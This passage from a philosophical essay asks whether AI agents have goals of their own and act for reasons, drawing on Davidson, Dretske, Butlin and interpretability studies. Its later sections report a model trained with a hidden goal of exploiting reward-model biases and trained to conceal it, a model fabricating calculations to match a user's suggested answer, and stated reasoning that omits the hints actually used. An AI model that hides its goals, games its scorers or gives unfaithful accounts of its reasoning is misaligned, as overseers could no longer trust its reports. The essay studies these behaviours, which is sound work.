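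A language model's bias towards whichever option comes first can hide a weak preference, but a strong preference will usually still show. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, a gap of 200 points between two options means that a model picks the better one 76% of the time. If a model favours the first option by 200 points and prefers one task to another by only 100, it will choose that task 85% of the time when it comes first and 36% of the time when it comes second, so the order decides which task it seems to prefer. If it prefers the task by 600 points, it will still choose it 91% of the time when it comes second. Wang and colleagues found gaps of more than 600 points between most models' favourite and least favourite kinds of question.

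A model can be unstable about close calls and still have desires, as people can. The evidence that models are averse to harm or tedious work is therefore much better than the evidence that they rank nationalities, since that ranking vanished when the model could decline to give one. It is harder to say whether models are less stable than people, because Wang and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, and Khan and colleagues compared the shifts in models' answers with differences between countries, not with how far people's answers shift when the options are reversed.

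For judging a particular action, instability within a task matters more than instability between conversations. Suppose the Lyon agent comes across an advertisement for cheap hotels in Marseille and starts comparing them. People get distracted like this too, and usually then remember what they were doing. If the agent went back to the timetable and bought the train ticket to Lyon, the detour would hardly suggest that it didn't want to get the user there. But if it booked her a room in Marseille, a desire to get her to Lyon would no longer explain what it did.

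## Whether a machine's goals are its own or its makers'

Suppose the Lyon agent works to get the user to Lyon however she words her request, ignores the hotels in Marseille and tries again when a payment fails. A critic could still deny that the goal is the agent's. The user wanted to get to Lyon, and the company that trained the agent wanted it to do what users ask. If the pro-attitude behind the purchase was theirs, then so was the reason, and the agent was only an instrument, like the user's bank card, that did not act for a reason.

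This objection combines three claims:

- The goal came from someone else.
- The goal still belongs to someone else.
- The system cannot revise the goal.

None of these follows from the others. A man may have started smoking because his friends smoked, and may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes, but the craving is still his, not his friends'.

### Upbringing, evolution and orders

Most human goals come from outside the person. A girl whose parents make her practise the violin may come to love it and keep playing even after they start wishing she would study law. Her parents' influence explains why she came to want to play, but the desire she acts on is her own.

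Evolution also gave people many of their goals. Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and goes to sleep until 2401 in a capsule carried by a robot. The sleeper can't steer, so the robot has to find its own energy, anticipate dangers and form alliances with other robots. It may take up century-long projects that the sleeper would have hated, and another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are only borrowed from the sleeper, then ours are only borrowed from our genes, because our bodies evolved to preserve those genes.

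A critic can answer that the robot has someone to borrow its goals from and we don't, because genes don't want anything. But an employee also has someone to borrow goals from. Suppose a manager tells her clerk to book her a train to Lyon. The clerk had no interest in Lyon until she gave him the task, and he may privately hope that she misses her meeting. He still books the train for a reason of his own, since he wants to do what she asks (or to keep his job) and believes that booking the train will achieve this. Her desire helped to cause his, but it is not part of his primary reason.

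A goal can belong to two people at once, so the fact that the user has a goal weakens the case for the agent only if the agent does not have it too. With some devices, the goal plainly belongs only to the user. Dennett describes an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size, weight and metal, and the new owner installs it to accept that coin. The purpose of its coin detector has changed, although nothing inside the machine has. But if the Lyon agent's user changes her mind and tells nobody, the agent will go on comparing trains to Lyon, so what it is pursuing no longer depends on what she wants.

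This isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal, because a thermostat also keeps heating a room after its owner starts to feel too warm. But it does show that whose purpose a system serves and what the system is pursuing are separate questions.

The claim about revision has the least to do with ownership. A father may be unable to stop wanting his children to be safe, however long he reflects, yet the want is clearly his own. A dog's wish for food is also its own, though the dog presumably can't reconsider it. But the clerk can refuse to book the train, and some philosophers think a real agent needs this kind of capacity.

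### Popa's case for human goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goals of AI systems remain human ones. She accepts that some are agents in the minimal sense that they are distinct from their environment and do things in it by themselves, according to a goal or norm. But she holds that the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the system.

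Popa's main example is software that monitors a person's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and when it finds them it advises the user to seek help. If the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa says that the software's workings can't fully explain this caution, and that it makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. She regards any goals a machine sets for itself as sub-goals that serve its designers' ends. She thinks animals are different, because their goals of survival and reproduction don't come from a research programme. In her view, even artificial organisms that could reproduce would do so for the sake of the project that created them.

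Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers fear that when a learning machine does harm, nobody will be responsible, because nobody could have predicted what it would learn. One example is a robot toy that learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Popa replies that the designers wanted the toy to entertain children, that toys should not injure them, and that the people who designed and tested it should have taken this into account. Popa therefore holds those people responsible, and perhaps also whoever certified the toy as safe.

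This is plausible, but people can be responsible for what another agent does, as a shepherd is for what a sheepdog does. Breeders selected the dog's ancestors for herding, the shepherd trained it, and its work serves the shepherd's livelihood, so its goals are almost as much the product of human purposes as a machine's. Yet the dog may strain to get at the sheep when the shepherd wants it to lie down. It runs because of its own wants, even though it is on the hill to serve the shepherd's purposes.

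Machines can also pursue goals that nobody set. The designers of the maze player wanted it to find the coin, but it learned to head for the top right corner instead. If the only goal were the designers', we would have to say that the player was trying to reach the coin and failing. But it takes an efficient route to the corner, and will go past the coin to get there. Popa could say that it has malfunctioned, and by the designers' standard it has. But we can predict where the player will go next from the goal of reaching the corner, and not from the designers' standard.

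### Dretske on why learning matters

Dretske's account of action suggests a more principled way to tell a system's own purposes from those of its builders. It starts from a problem he set out in 1990, in a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*. An inner state can have both a meaning and effects without the meaning explaining the effects. A letter thrown on a fire fuels the fire whatever is written on it. If beliefs were like this, nobody would do anything because of *what* they believed.

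Dretske's answer, as Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, is that the content of a state explains behaviour only if learning gave the state its role. An output of some type B is an action only if

1. the system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature of its environment, E,
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

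The particular output must also result from an R-state by the route that learning established.

For example, a bird may have a visual state that occurs when a red pellet is in view. It pecks at various things as it explores, finds that red pellets taste good, and comes to peck whenever it is in this state. The state came to cause pecking because it occurred when red pellets were present. If it had occurred when gravel was present instead, pecking would not have been rewarded. Dretske therefore says that the bird thinks there is a red pellet in front of it and pecks because it thinks so.

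In a thermostat, too, the bend of a metal strip correlates with the temperature, and this correlation is why the strip controls the heating. But an engineer noticed the correlation and connected the strip to the heating, so what the strip indicates explains what the *engineer* did. In the bird, the connection came from its own experience with pellets.

In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks five years earlier. Dretske may have meant only that builders can't install intelligence ready-made. He once told Dennett that an artefact could acquire states with a meaning of their own, though it could not have them when it was created. On that reading, a network that learns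 from its own results could qualify as intelligent, as the bird does.

A reply to Dretske from the same year, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), argues that builders could largely determine in advance what a machine's state will come to represent. They could give the machine a state that represents nothing when it leaves the factory but is bound to acquire a particular content once the machine starts dealing with the world.

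Dennett objected that evolution or design should do as well as learning. Natural selection also works by trial and error, but over generations. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn anything. It has this tendency because earlier cuckoos that removed the eggs had fewer rivals for food and did better. If learning can give a state its role because of what the state indicates, it is hard to see why natural selection could not.

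Dretske accepted that his view leaves no room for innate beliefs. The cuckoo makes this easier to accept, since even Dennett, who thinks the chick's behaviour has a purpose, says that the chick surely has no inkling of it. Butlin adds that without the learning condition, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, though he admits that this reply is not fully satisfying. But if Dennett is right, the critic of machines has a weaker case, because a goal that an engineer put into a machine could be the machine's own even if the machine had never learned anything.

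### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin accepts Dretske's learning condition but thinks the account still counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it gave each category a probability for each picture, and the training procedure compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted its weights. AlexNet developed an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas and produces the answer "panda", and training preserved this arrangement because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet it isn't pursuing anything. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

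Engineers call this kind of training supervised learning. The feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, and each output affects the situation the system faces next. To do well over a whole game, a system may have to make a move that brings no reward now but makes a later reward possible. Butlin calls making such moves instrumental behaviour. On his amended account, an entity is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about what outputs lead to, and its function is to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

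His main example is a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, it calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

R + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

This has the same form as the correction to the maze player's value estimates, except that the estimates are for actions instead of positions. R is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and *a′* is the action with the highest estimate in the new situation, *s′*. The learning rate is the fraction of the error that the program adds to its old estimate.

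Suppose a robot starts at a fork. Turning left takes it to a door and earns nothing, but opening the door earns a reward of 10. Turning right earns a reward of 2 immediately. Either reward ends the episode. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, and let all the estimates start at zero.

The first time the robot turns left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for turning left stays at zero. When the robot opens the door, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and adding half of this raises the estimate for opening the door to 5. The next time the robot turns left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning left rises to 2.25. The table shows how the estimates continue to change.

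| Times the robot has taken the action | Opening the door | Turning left | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.19 | 1.88 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 | 2 |

By its second left turn, the robot's estimate for turning left is higher than anything turning right could earn. But if it turned right first and always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would keep turning right forever. Programs like this therefore make some moves at random while learning.

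Turning left never earns a reward directly. The robot learns to turn left because of what this leads to, even though it has no map and nothing in it represents the door when it turns. The programmers chose the reward but not the left turn, and they may not even have known where the door was. Butlin argues that we explain such behaviour by attributing a goal to the whole system, because the system as a whole interacts with the environment over an episode.

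Such a goal is less than a pro-attitude. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit. His account also ties a system's goal to the reward that shaped it. On this view, a maze player that heads for an empty corner fails to achieve its goal, although anyone watching would say it had achieved a different one. And since programmers choose the reward, a critic like Popa could accept much of this account and still trace the goal back to the programmers. The maze player's actual behaviour is better evidence that a machine can have a goal its makers don't share.

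### Where assistant training falls

According to Butlin, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent. Its output can't change the finished documents it learns from, so it can't learn to choose words for their effects, even though doing so would be useful once people use the model to write. Butlin allows that it might learn to consider which words could follow the next one, but he would not count this as agency if its only purpose was to predict the next word more accurately.

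Training on sample conversations doesn't change this, because it is also much like supervised learning. Butlin considers a system that learns to copy each move a reinforcement learner would make. He denies that the copy is an agent, even if it behaves identically, because the consequences of the moves shaped the original's learning but not the copy's. An assistant that had learned only from sample conversations would be the same kind of copy, and the originals would be the people who wrote the assistant's replies.

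Reinforcement learning could make the difference. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI trained this way to give responses that people rated highly, but he doesn't say whether it was an agent. The answer seems to depend on what counts as one output. If an output is a whole reply, the model writes a reply, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. This is like choosing among slot machines, where a player must learn which pays best but no choice affects what comes next. Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are not generally agents. If an output is a single token, each one changes the input for the next, and the final score can reward early tokens for what they led to.

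Training on long tasks with tools fits Butlin's account more clearly. A model might search some files, read the results, edit a program and receive a reward only if the program passes its tests. Each command changes what the model reads next, and training strengthens early steps that led to success. The Lyon agent meets Butlin's conditions if it learned to book travel by attempting bookings and receiving rewards for the ones that worked, but not if it only learned to predict records of human clerks at work. Many assistants have had both kinds of training. On his account, a system can become an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after training ends.

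On this account, two systems with identical weights could buy the same ticket, and only one would have acted, because they acquired those weights in different ways. Butlin accepts this kind of result. He also thinks a perfect replica of a human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. Davidson took a similar view of what such a replica could think, but his account of *reasons* depends on which beliefs and pro-attitudes cause an action, not on the training that produced them. It therefore seems better to treat a system's training as evidence. A system that learned from the consequences of its outputs is more likely to choose them for their consequences, but experimenters could also find the same disposition in a copy.

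### Whether an agent must be able to revise its ends

Formosa and colleagues think that objectives set in advance rule out genuine agency, and they require still more for what they call *autonomous* agency. An autonomous agent must be able to generate, change and rank its own goals. It must also have a range of worthwhile options and be able to reflect critically on the values it uses to choose among them. They compare current AI systems to people brought up under severe oppression, because the systems have "values" that other people imposed on them and that they can't critically revise.

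This comparison supports the claim that AI systems are not autonomous, but it undermines the claim that they have no goals. A woman brought up to believe that she must obey her husband may not be autonomous when she gives up her job because he tells her to, but she still acts, and does so for a reason. Formosa and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man stuck in a pit can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He is hardly directing his own life, but if he drinks the water now because he is thirsty, he acts for a reason.

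*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) argues that machines should reason about which ends are worth having. The paper responds to Stuart Russell, who thinks giving machines fixed objectives is a mistake because people, like King Midas, are bad at specifying what they want. Russell proposes that machines should try to work out people's objectives while remaining uncertain about them, which would give the machines an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch them off. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because what people want is not always good. In their view, a machine that is extremely efficient at achieving something pointless isn't really intelligent.

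This may be good advice for designers, but it is too strict as a condition for acting. People often do pointless things intentionally, and a man who gives in to an urge to drink a can of paint need not think it worth doing. It would also be hard for a machine to meet the condition to the critic's satisfaction, because it would have to assess its ends by some standard, and if that standard came from its training, the critic could say it was the makers'. (Wright and Sparks don't make this objection, and they don't require machines to be free in the way Kant thought moral agents must be.) People also judge their ends by standards they mostly learned from others. If a standard can be someone's own although they never chose it, it is unclear why a goal can't be too.

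Current assistants can do some of what these philosophers ask. They refuse some requests, as several models did when Zhou and Ackerman's imaginary sponsor planned to fund something harmful. The Lyon agent might point out Friday's strike and suggest the user hold her meeting by video, as a good clerk might with his manager.

But the clerk may come to think that most business trips are a waste of money, and this may change how he does his job from then on. The conversation won't change the Lyon agent's weights, so unless its software saves notes, it will approach the next user's trip exactly as it approached this one. Only its developers can change its underlying dispositions. This is a good reason to hold them responsible for what it keeps doing, but it doesn't make the goal of this run theirs. Similarly, if a woman with severe amnesia decides one morning to visit her sister and takes the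 bus at noon, she does so because she wants to see her, even if she has forgotten the decision by evening.

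## Whether the reason produced the output

Suppose the Lyon agent wants to get its user there by noon, believes the 41-euro train will do it, and buys the ticket. It may still not have bought the ticket for that reason. Perhaps training left it with a habit of buying whatever a booking site lists first, and the site listed that train first. The habit would produce the same receipt, but the want and the belief would then be like Larry's wish for a cream soda, which favoured his trip to the barber even if it wasn't why he went.

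Davidson thought that only causation could mark the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival answer from philosophers who explain actions by their purposes instead of their causes. In its example, Mary eats some asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On this view, no further fact makes health her reason, whereas a follower of Davidson takes these facts as signs of which reason caused her to eat. Both would ask whether the Lyon agent would have bought the train ticket if the site had listed the coach first, and whether it would have bought it if the train got in at one o'clock.

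### The climber and the wild pigs

Davidson noticed that a reason can cause what it favours without the agent acting on that reason. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. The climber had a primary reason for letting go, and it caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that there is no description under which he did it intentionally, so by Davidson's criterion it was not an action.

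A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but it is much less clear that he killed the victim intentionally.

Davidson required that the reason cause the action "in the right way", and philosophers have tried to say what that way is. One proposal is that events must follow the agent's plan, which they did not in the case of the pigs. Keil replies that events never match a plan exactly, because plans leave most details blank. Just as Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, a gunman's plan neither includes nor excludes pigs. Another proposal forbids any gap between the mental state and the movement. This deals with the climber's attack of nerves,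 but it would also exclude many clear cases of intentional action, because ordinary actions have such gaps too.

Others say that the agent's desire must keep guiding the movement as it happens. This seems true of people, but guiding also seems to be something an agent does, which is what the theory was supposed to explain in terms of causes. Alvin Goldman proposed leaving the details to neuroscience, and David Armstrong compared the climber to a computer whose internal processes have become disorganised. Keil answers that there are no right or wrong ways of causing something in nature. For example, a medicine's side effects differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them.

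Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a reason to cause an action. He thought a complete account would amount to a strict law connecting beliefs and desires with actions, and he denied that there could be such a law. No solution has won general agreement since.

### A ticket bought by accident

In an invented case like the climber's, the Lyon agent is comparing fares and writes in its notes that the user must arrive by noon and that only the 41-euro train will get her there. The note makes the record too long for the software, which crashes. When the software restarts, it submits whatever order is open, which happens to be the order for the train. If the agent had the want and the belief, they caused the purchase, because without them there would have been no note and no crash. They also counted in favour of it. But the agent did not buy the ticket intentionally, just as the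 climber did not drop his partner intentionally.

The problem is that the content of the note made no difference. An equally long note in favour of the coach would have led to the same train ticket. Brewer diagnoses the climber's case in the same way. Her want and belief give her a reason to let go, but that fact plays no part in why they loosen her grip.

The pigs example also has a counterpart. Suppose the agent sends the purchase command and the site rejects it, but a clerk sees the error message, feels sorry for the user, and books the same train by hand. The agent acted intentionally, since it sent the command in order to get her a ticket, but it would be odd to say that it intentionally got her the ticket.

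An engineer can restore the Lyon agent to its state before the purchase, change the note's recommendation without changing the note's length, and see what the agent buys. Nobody can do the same with the climber to see what his hands would have done if he had believed something else. Keil objects that such comparisons cannot repair Davidson's definition, which mentions only the actual causes. But someone judging a particular purchase needs evidence more than a definition. If the agent's purchases match the note's recommendations across dozens of such changes, the original purchase was probably not a fluke.

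### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions by design

Some programs seem to meet Davidson's requirement by construction. In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned Bratman's theory of intention into a design for software, which engineers call the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. A program of this kind has a store for each of the three states, along with a library of plans. It repeats a cycle in which it

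1. updates its "beliefs" from what has just happened,
2. finds plans that would achieve one of its "desires" if those beliefs were true,
3. picks one and adds it to its "intentions",
4. carries out the next step of an intention, and
5. drops any intention that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

Rao and Georgeff also turned Bratman's point about the stability of intentions into a setting, letting designers choose how persistently a program keeps an intention. A blindly committed program keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded one also gives up the intention if it comes to believe that success is impossible, and an open-minded one gives it up if it no longer has the goal.

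A BDI travel program might hold the belief "coach arrives 13:10" and the desire "user in Lyon by 12:00". Together these would lead the program to select a plan to buy the train ticket. The plan would become an intention, which would lead to the purchase. These steps follow the order in the standard theory, and an engineer can read each one to check that nothing like the climber's nerves came in between.

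Drew McDermott had warned against relying on such labels, which he called "wishful mnemonics", in a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who names a routine UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone still thinks it understands.

The BDI program partly passes this test. If we rename the stores A, B and C, they still differ in what their entries do. Entries in A change when the timetable does, entries in B stay until the world matches them, and the program tends not to reconsider entries in C. But once we replace "coach arrives 13:10" with "G0034", it is hard to see what makes the entry about a coach. The programmer knew what coaches were, but the program may know no more about them than Davidson's computer did about flights from Turin. So the design guarantees that the program's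 "beliefs" and "desires" cause its outputs in an orderly way, but not that they are beliefs and desires. Language models present nearly the reverse difficulty. Their states are much more plausibly about coaches, but nobody designed the process that leads from those states to the purchase.

### Searching ahead

In some reinforcement-learning systems, training itself can produce separate states that resemble beliefs and desires. A *model-based* system uses a model of its environment to predict the results of possible actions, and it searches for the action with the best predicted results. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that such systems are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons. Dung sets out the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. The system represents which states its actions lead to and how valuable those states are,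 and it uses both to choose an action. It therefore acts on facts that count in favour of the action, given its goals.

The robot at the fork is *model-free*. It ends up with estimates of 9 for turning left and 2 for turning right, but no record of why left is better. A *model-based* robot would store the facts that left leads to the door and that a reward of 10 is behind the door, and would calculate the estimate of 9 when needed.

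Suppose someone empties the room behind the door and sends both robots a signal to say so. The model-based robot changes one entry in its model, calculates that turning left is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0, and turns right at once. The model-free robot cannot use the signal because it has no model to update. It keeps going left and finding nothing, and its estimates fall a little each time. With the same learning rate as before, it goes left five more times before its estimate for that turn drops below 2. Its estimate, like the maze player's, serves as both a belief and a desire, so neither can change without the other.

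*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends the simpler robot. ("System 1" is psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking.) The paper starts from the point that people are capable of intent and habitually think in both fast and slow ways. A driver who turns towards her office without thinking about it is still driving to work. But the paper also concedes that several processes may inform any human decision, while a typical model-free system just looks up its response. The driver can turn round if she hears on the radio that the office has closed, because her habit responds to her beliefs in a way that the robot's does not.

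Dung objects that even model-based search isn't enough. Similar calculations may also occur in the parts of the human brain that control movement. A person can't experience these calculations or reflect on them, and we don't count their results as the person's reasons. Dung thinks a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. By beliefs, he means structured information that the system can combine with different motives and correct in light of evidence. He leaves open whether a system that falls short of these conditions could also act for reasons.

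The condition about combining information with different motives roughly captures the difference between the two robots. The condition about reflection is harder to justify on Davidson's account, which doesn't require an agent to go through the practical syllogism, let alone review it. Dung's example raises a real difficulty, since a search may belong to part of a system and not to the whole. That difficulty has less force for the model-based robot, whose search decides where the whole robot goes, than for a calculation that adjusts one finger.

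### What the system would do if the result were guaranteed

One way to find out why an agent did something is to imagine that it could have the result for free. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this idea to define intention. Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother to water them, so in watering them she intends to make them grow. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome *O* by doing *a* if some alternative *b* would have been at least as good for it, had *b* also been guaranteed to cause *O*:

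EV(*a*) ≤ EV(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have made it).

The definition separates what an agent wants from side effects it merely foresees. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, but if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

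Under the weights given earlier, the Lyon agent valued the 41-euro train at 54 and the 29-euro coach at −27. Suppose the coach were guaranteed to get the user there by noon whenever the train would have. The coach would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 29 = 66, which is more than the train's 54, so the agent intended her to arrive by noon. With the same guarantee, buying nothing would be worth even more, at 95. Now suppose the coach ticket were instead guaranteed to overdraw her account, as the train ticket did. If the agent gives the overdraft no weight, the coach is still worth −27, so the agent did not intend the overdraft.

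Agents often have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, but she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an outcome to be intended as part of a set, provided that no smaller set would be enough. This condition excludes receiving the charity's newsletter, which also results from Alice's donation but plays no part in her decision.

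An agent's purchases don't reveal its weights, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. In the Lyon case, the user might mention that a colleague is already driving her there on Thursday night. If the agent points out that she no longer needs a ticket, it probably would have bought one to get her there by noon. If it buys the ticket anyway, arriving by noon was not enough of a reason by itself, and perhaps the agent buys a ticket whenever a message looks like a request for one.

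Ward and colleagues applied this test to programs that learn to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Like the maze player, one such program continued to the end of the level even when other researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did not continue to the end when the coin was in front of it.

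They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model told the user to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. In another test, the model was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple.

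In another example, the test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model realise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than the outcome it was meant to guarantee. Someone who tells the Lyon agent about the colleague's car may likewise change what it thinks she is asking for.

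The behavioural test is also too permissive. A thermostat passes it, because it leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test applies to a very broad range of systems, and they think it is appropriate only to the extent that a system behaves like a rational agent. The climber passes too, because if he had been about to lose the weight on the rope anyway, he would not have had the thought that unnerved him and would have kept his grip. The version that refers to the agent's own beliefs and values excludes him only because it assumes that the agent chose what it did, and the climber did not choose to let go. Telling a choice from a slip requires looking at what happened between the reason and the behaviour.

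### Planned rhymes

Researchers can test to some extent whether a reason produced a language model's output. The clearest results come from using circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares rhymes in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

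To check whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed the ones for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they instead suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They also planted either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the planted word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a line that led sensibly to that word. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, planting "green" led to a line about a meadow.

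The model's representation of the end of a line affects its choice of the words that lead up to it, and a different representation leads to different words that suit it. The climber's want and belief, by contrast, bypass his ability to choose how to move. However, Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

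In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They used 1,050 opening lines from ten rhyme families. For each pair of families, they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for the other, and added the difference to the activations at a single token while the model was writing. This made most models switch to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed at all.

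The researchers then tested whether the words before the rhyme were leading up to it. They removed the opening line and the last word of the second line, and asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had chosen the words "And stood for years, enduring every" to lead up to "trick", it should be likely to supply "trick" again even without the line it had to rhyme with. All 23 models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance. In a separate question-answering experiment, steering a model towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also made it more likely to write "a" rather than "an" before the answer.

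*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the Qwen-3 models, some of which Maar and colleagues also tested. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, which rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering. But these models did not seem to choose their earlier words to suit the rhyme. The two studies measured this differently, so it is unclear how far they disagree. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read off the coming rhyme from places where swapping the activations redirects it. As with the Othello network, the evidence from swapping activations is what bears on whether a plan produced the words.

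Planning a rhyme falls short of acting for a reason. The plan is most like an intention, and the experiments don't show what made the model favour a rhyme. They do show that a network that produces one token at a time can choose a token for the sake of a later one. The fact that a language model picks one word at a time therefore doesn't rule out that it bought a ticket in order to get someone to Lyon.

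### A hidden goal and a habit

Lindsey and colleagues also traced something more like a pro-attitude, in a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. Those researchers trained it on fictional reports of odd biases in the networks that score assistants' responses, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. It began to exploit others that it had seen only in the reports, for example by ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from these networks. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this goal.

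Lindsey and colleagues found that one internal feature for the biases was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they took the same messages out of the conversational format. Suppressing the group of features related to the biases cut the chance that the model would start the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. So the state that gave the model a reason to add the verse also helped cause it to do so.

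When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for the scorers' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary features for herbs and recipes, which training seems to have connected directly to chocolate, contributed most. The model was rather like Larry, with a reason for its answer and another cause that had a larger effect. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the reason did make a difference. Human motives can be mixed in the same way, as when a smoker lights a cigarette partly because she wants one and partly because she always has one with coffee. Davidson's account requires the reason to be a cause, and requiring it to be the only cause would be too strict.

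### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A model's account of what it did can be wrong even when it is not deceptive, so asking the system, though much easier, may not settle the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other works out that it must end in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

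This is a mistake about a method, not a reason. A cricketer who catches a ball may be wrong about how she judged its path, but she still ran to where it was going because she wanted to catch it. In a more worrying example, the researchers asked the model for a multiple of the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate figure that would lead there. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

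Larger studies suggest that this is common. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) for new questions, and the reasoning they gave for it almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for models that reason at length before they answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was about 39%. Maar and colleagues point out that such a model must in some sense have settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning that led up to it.

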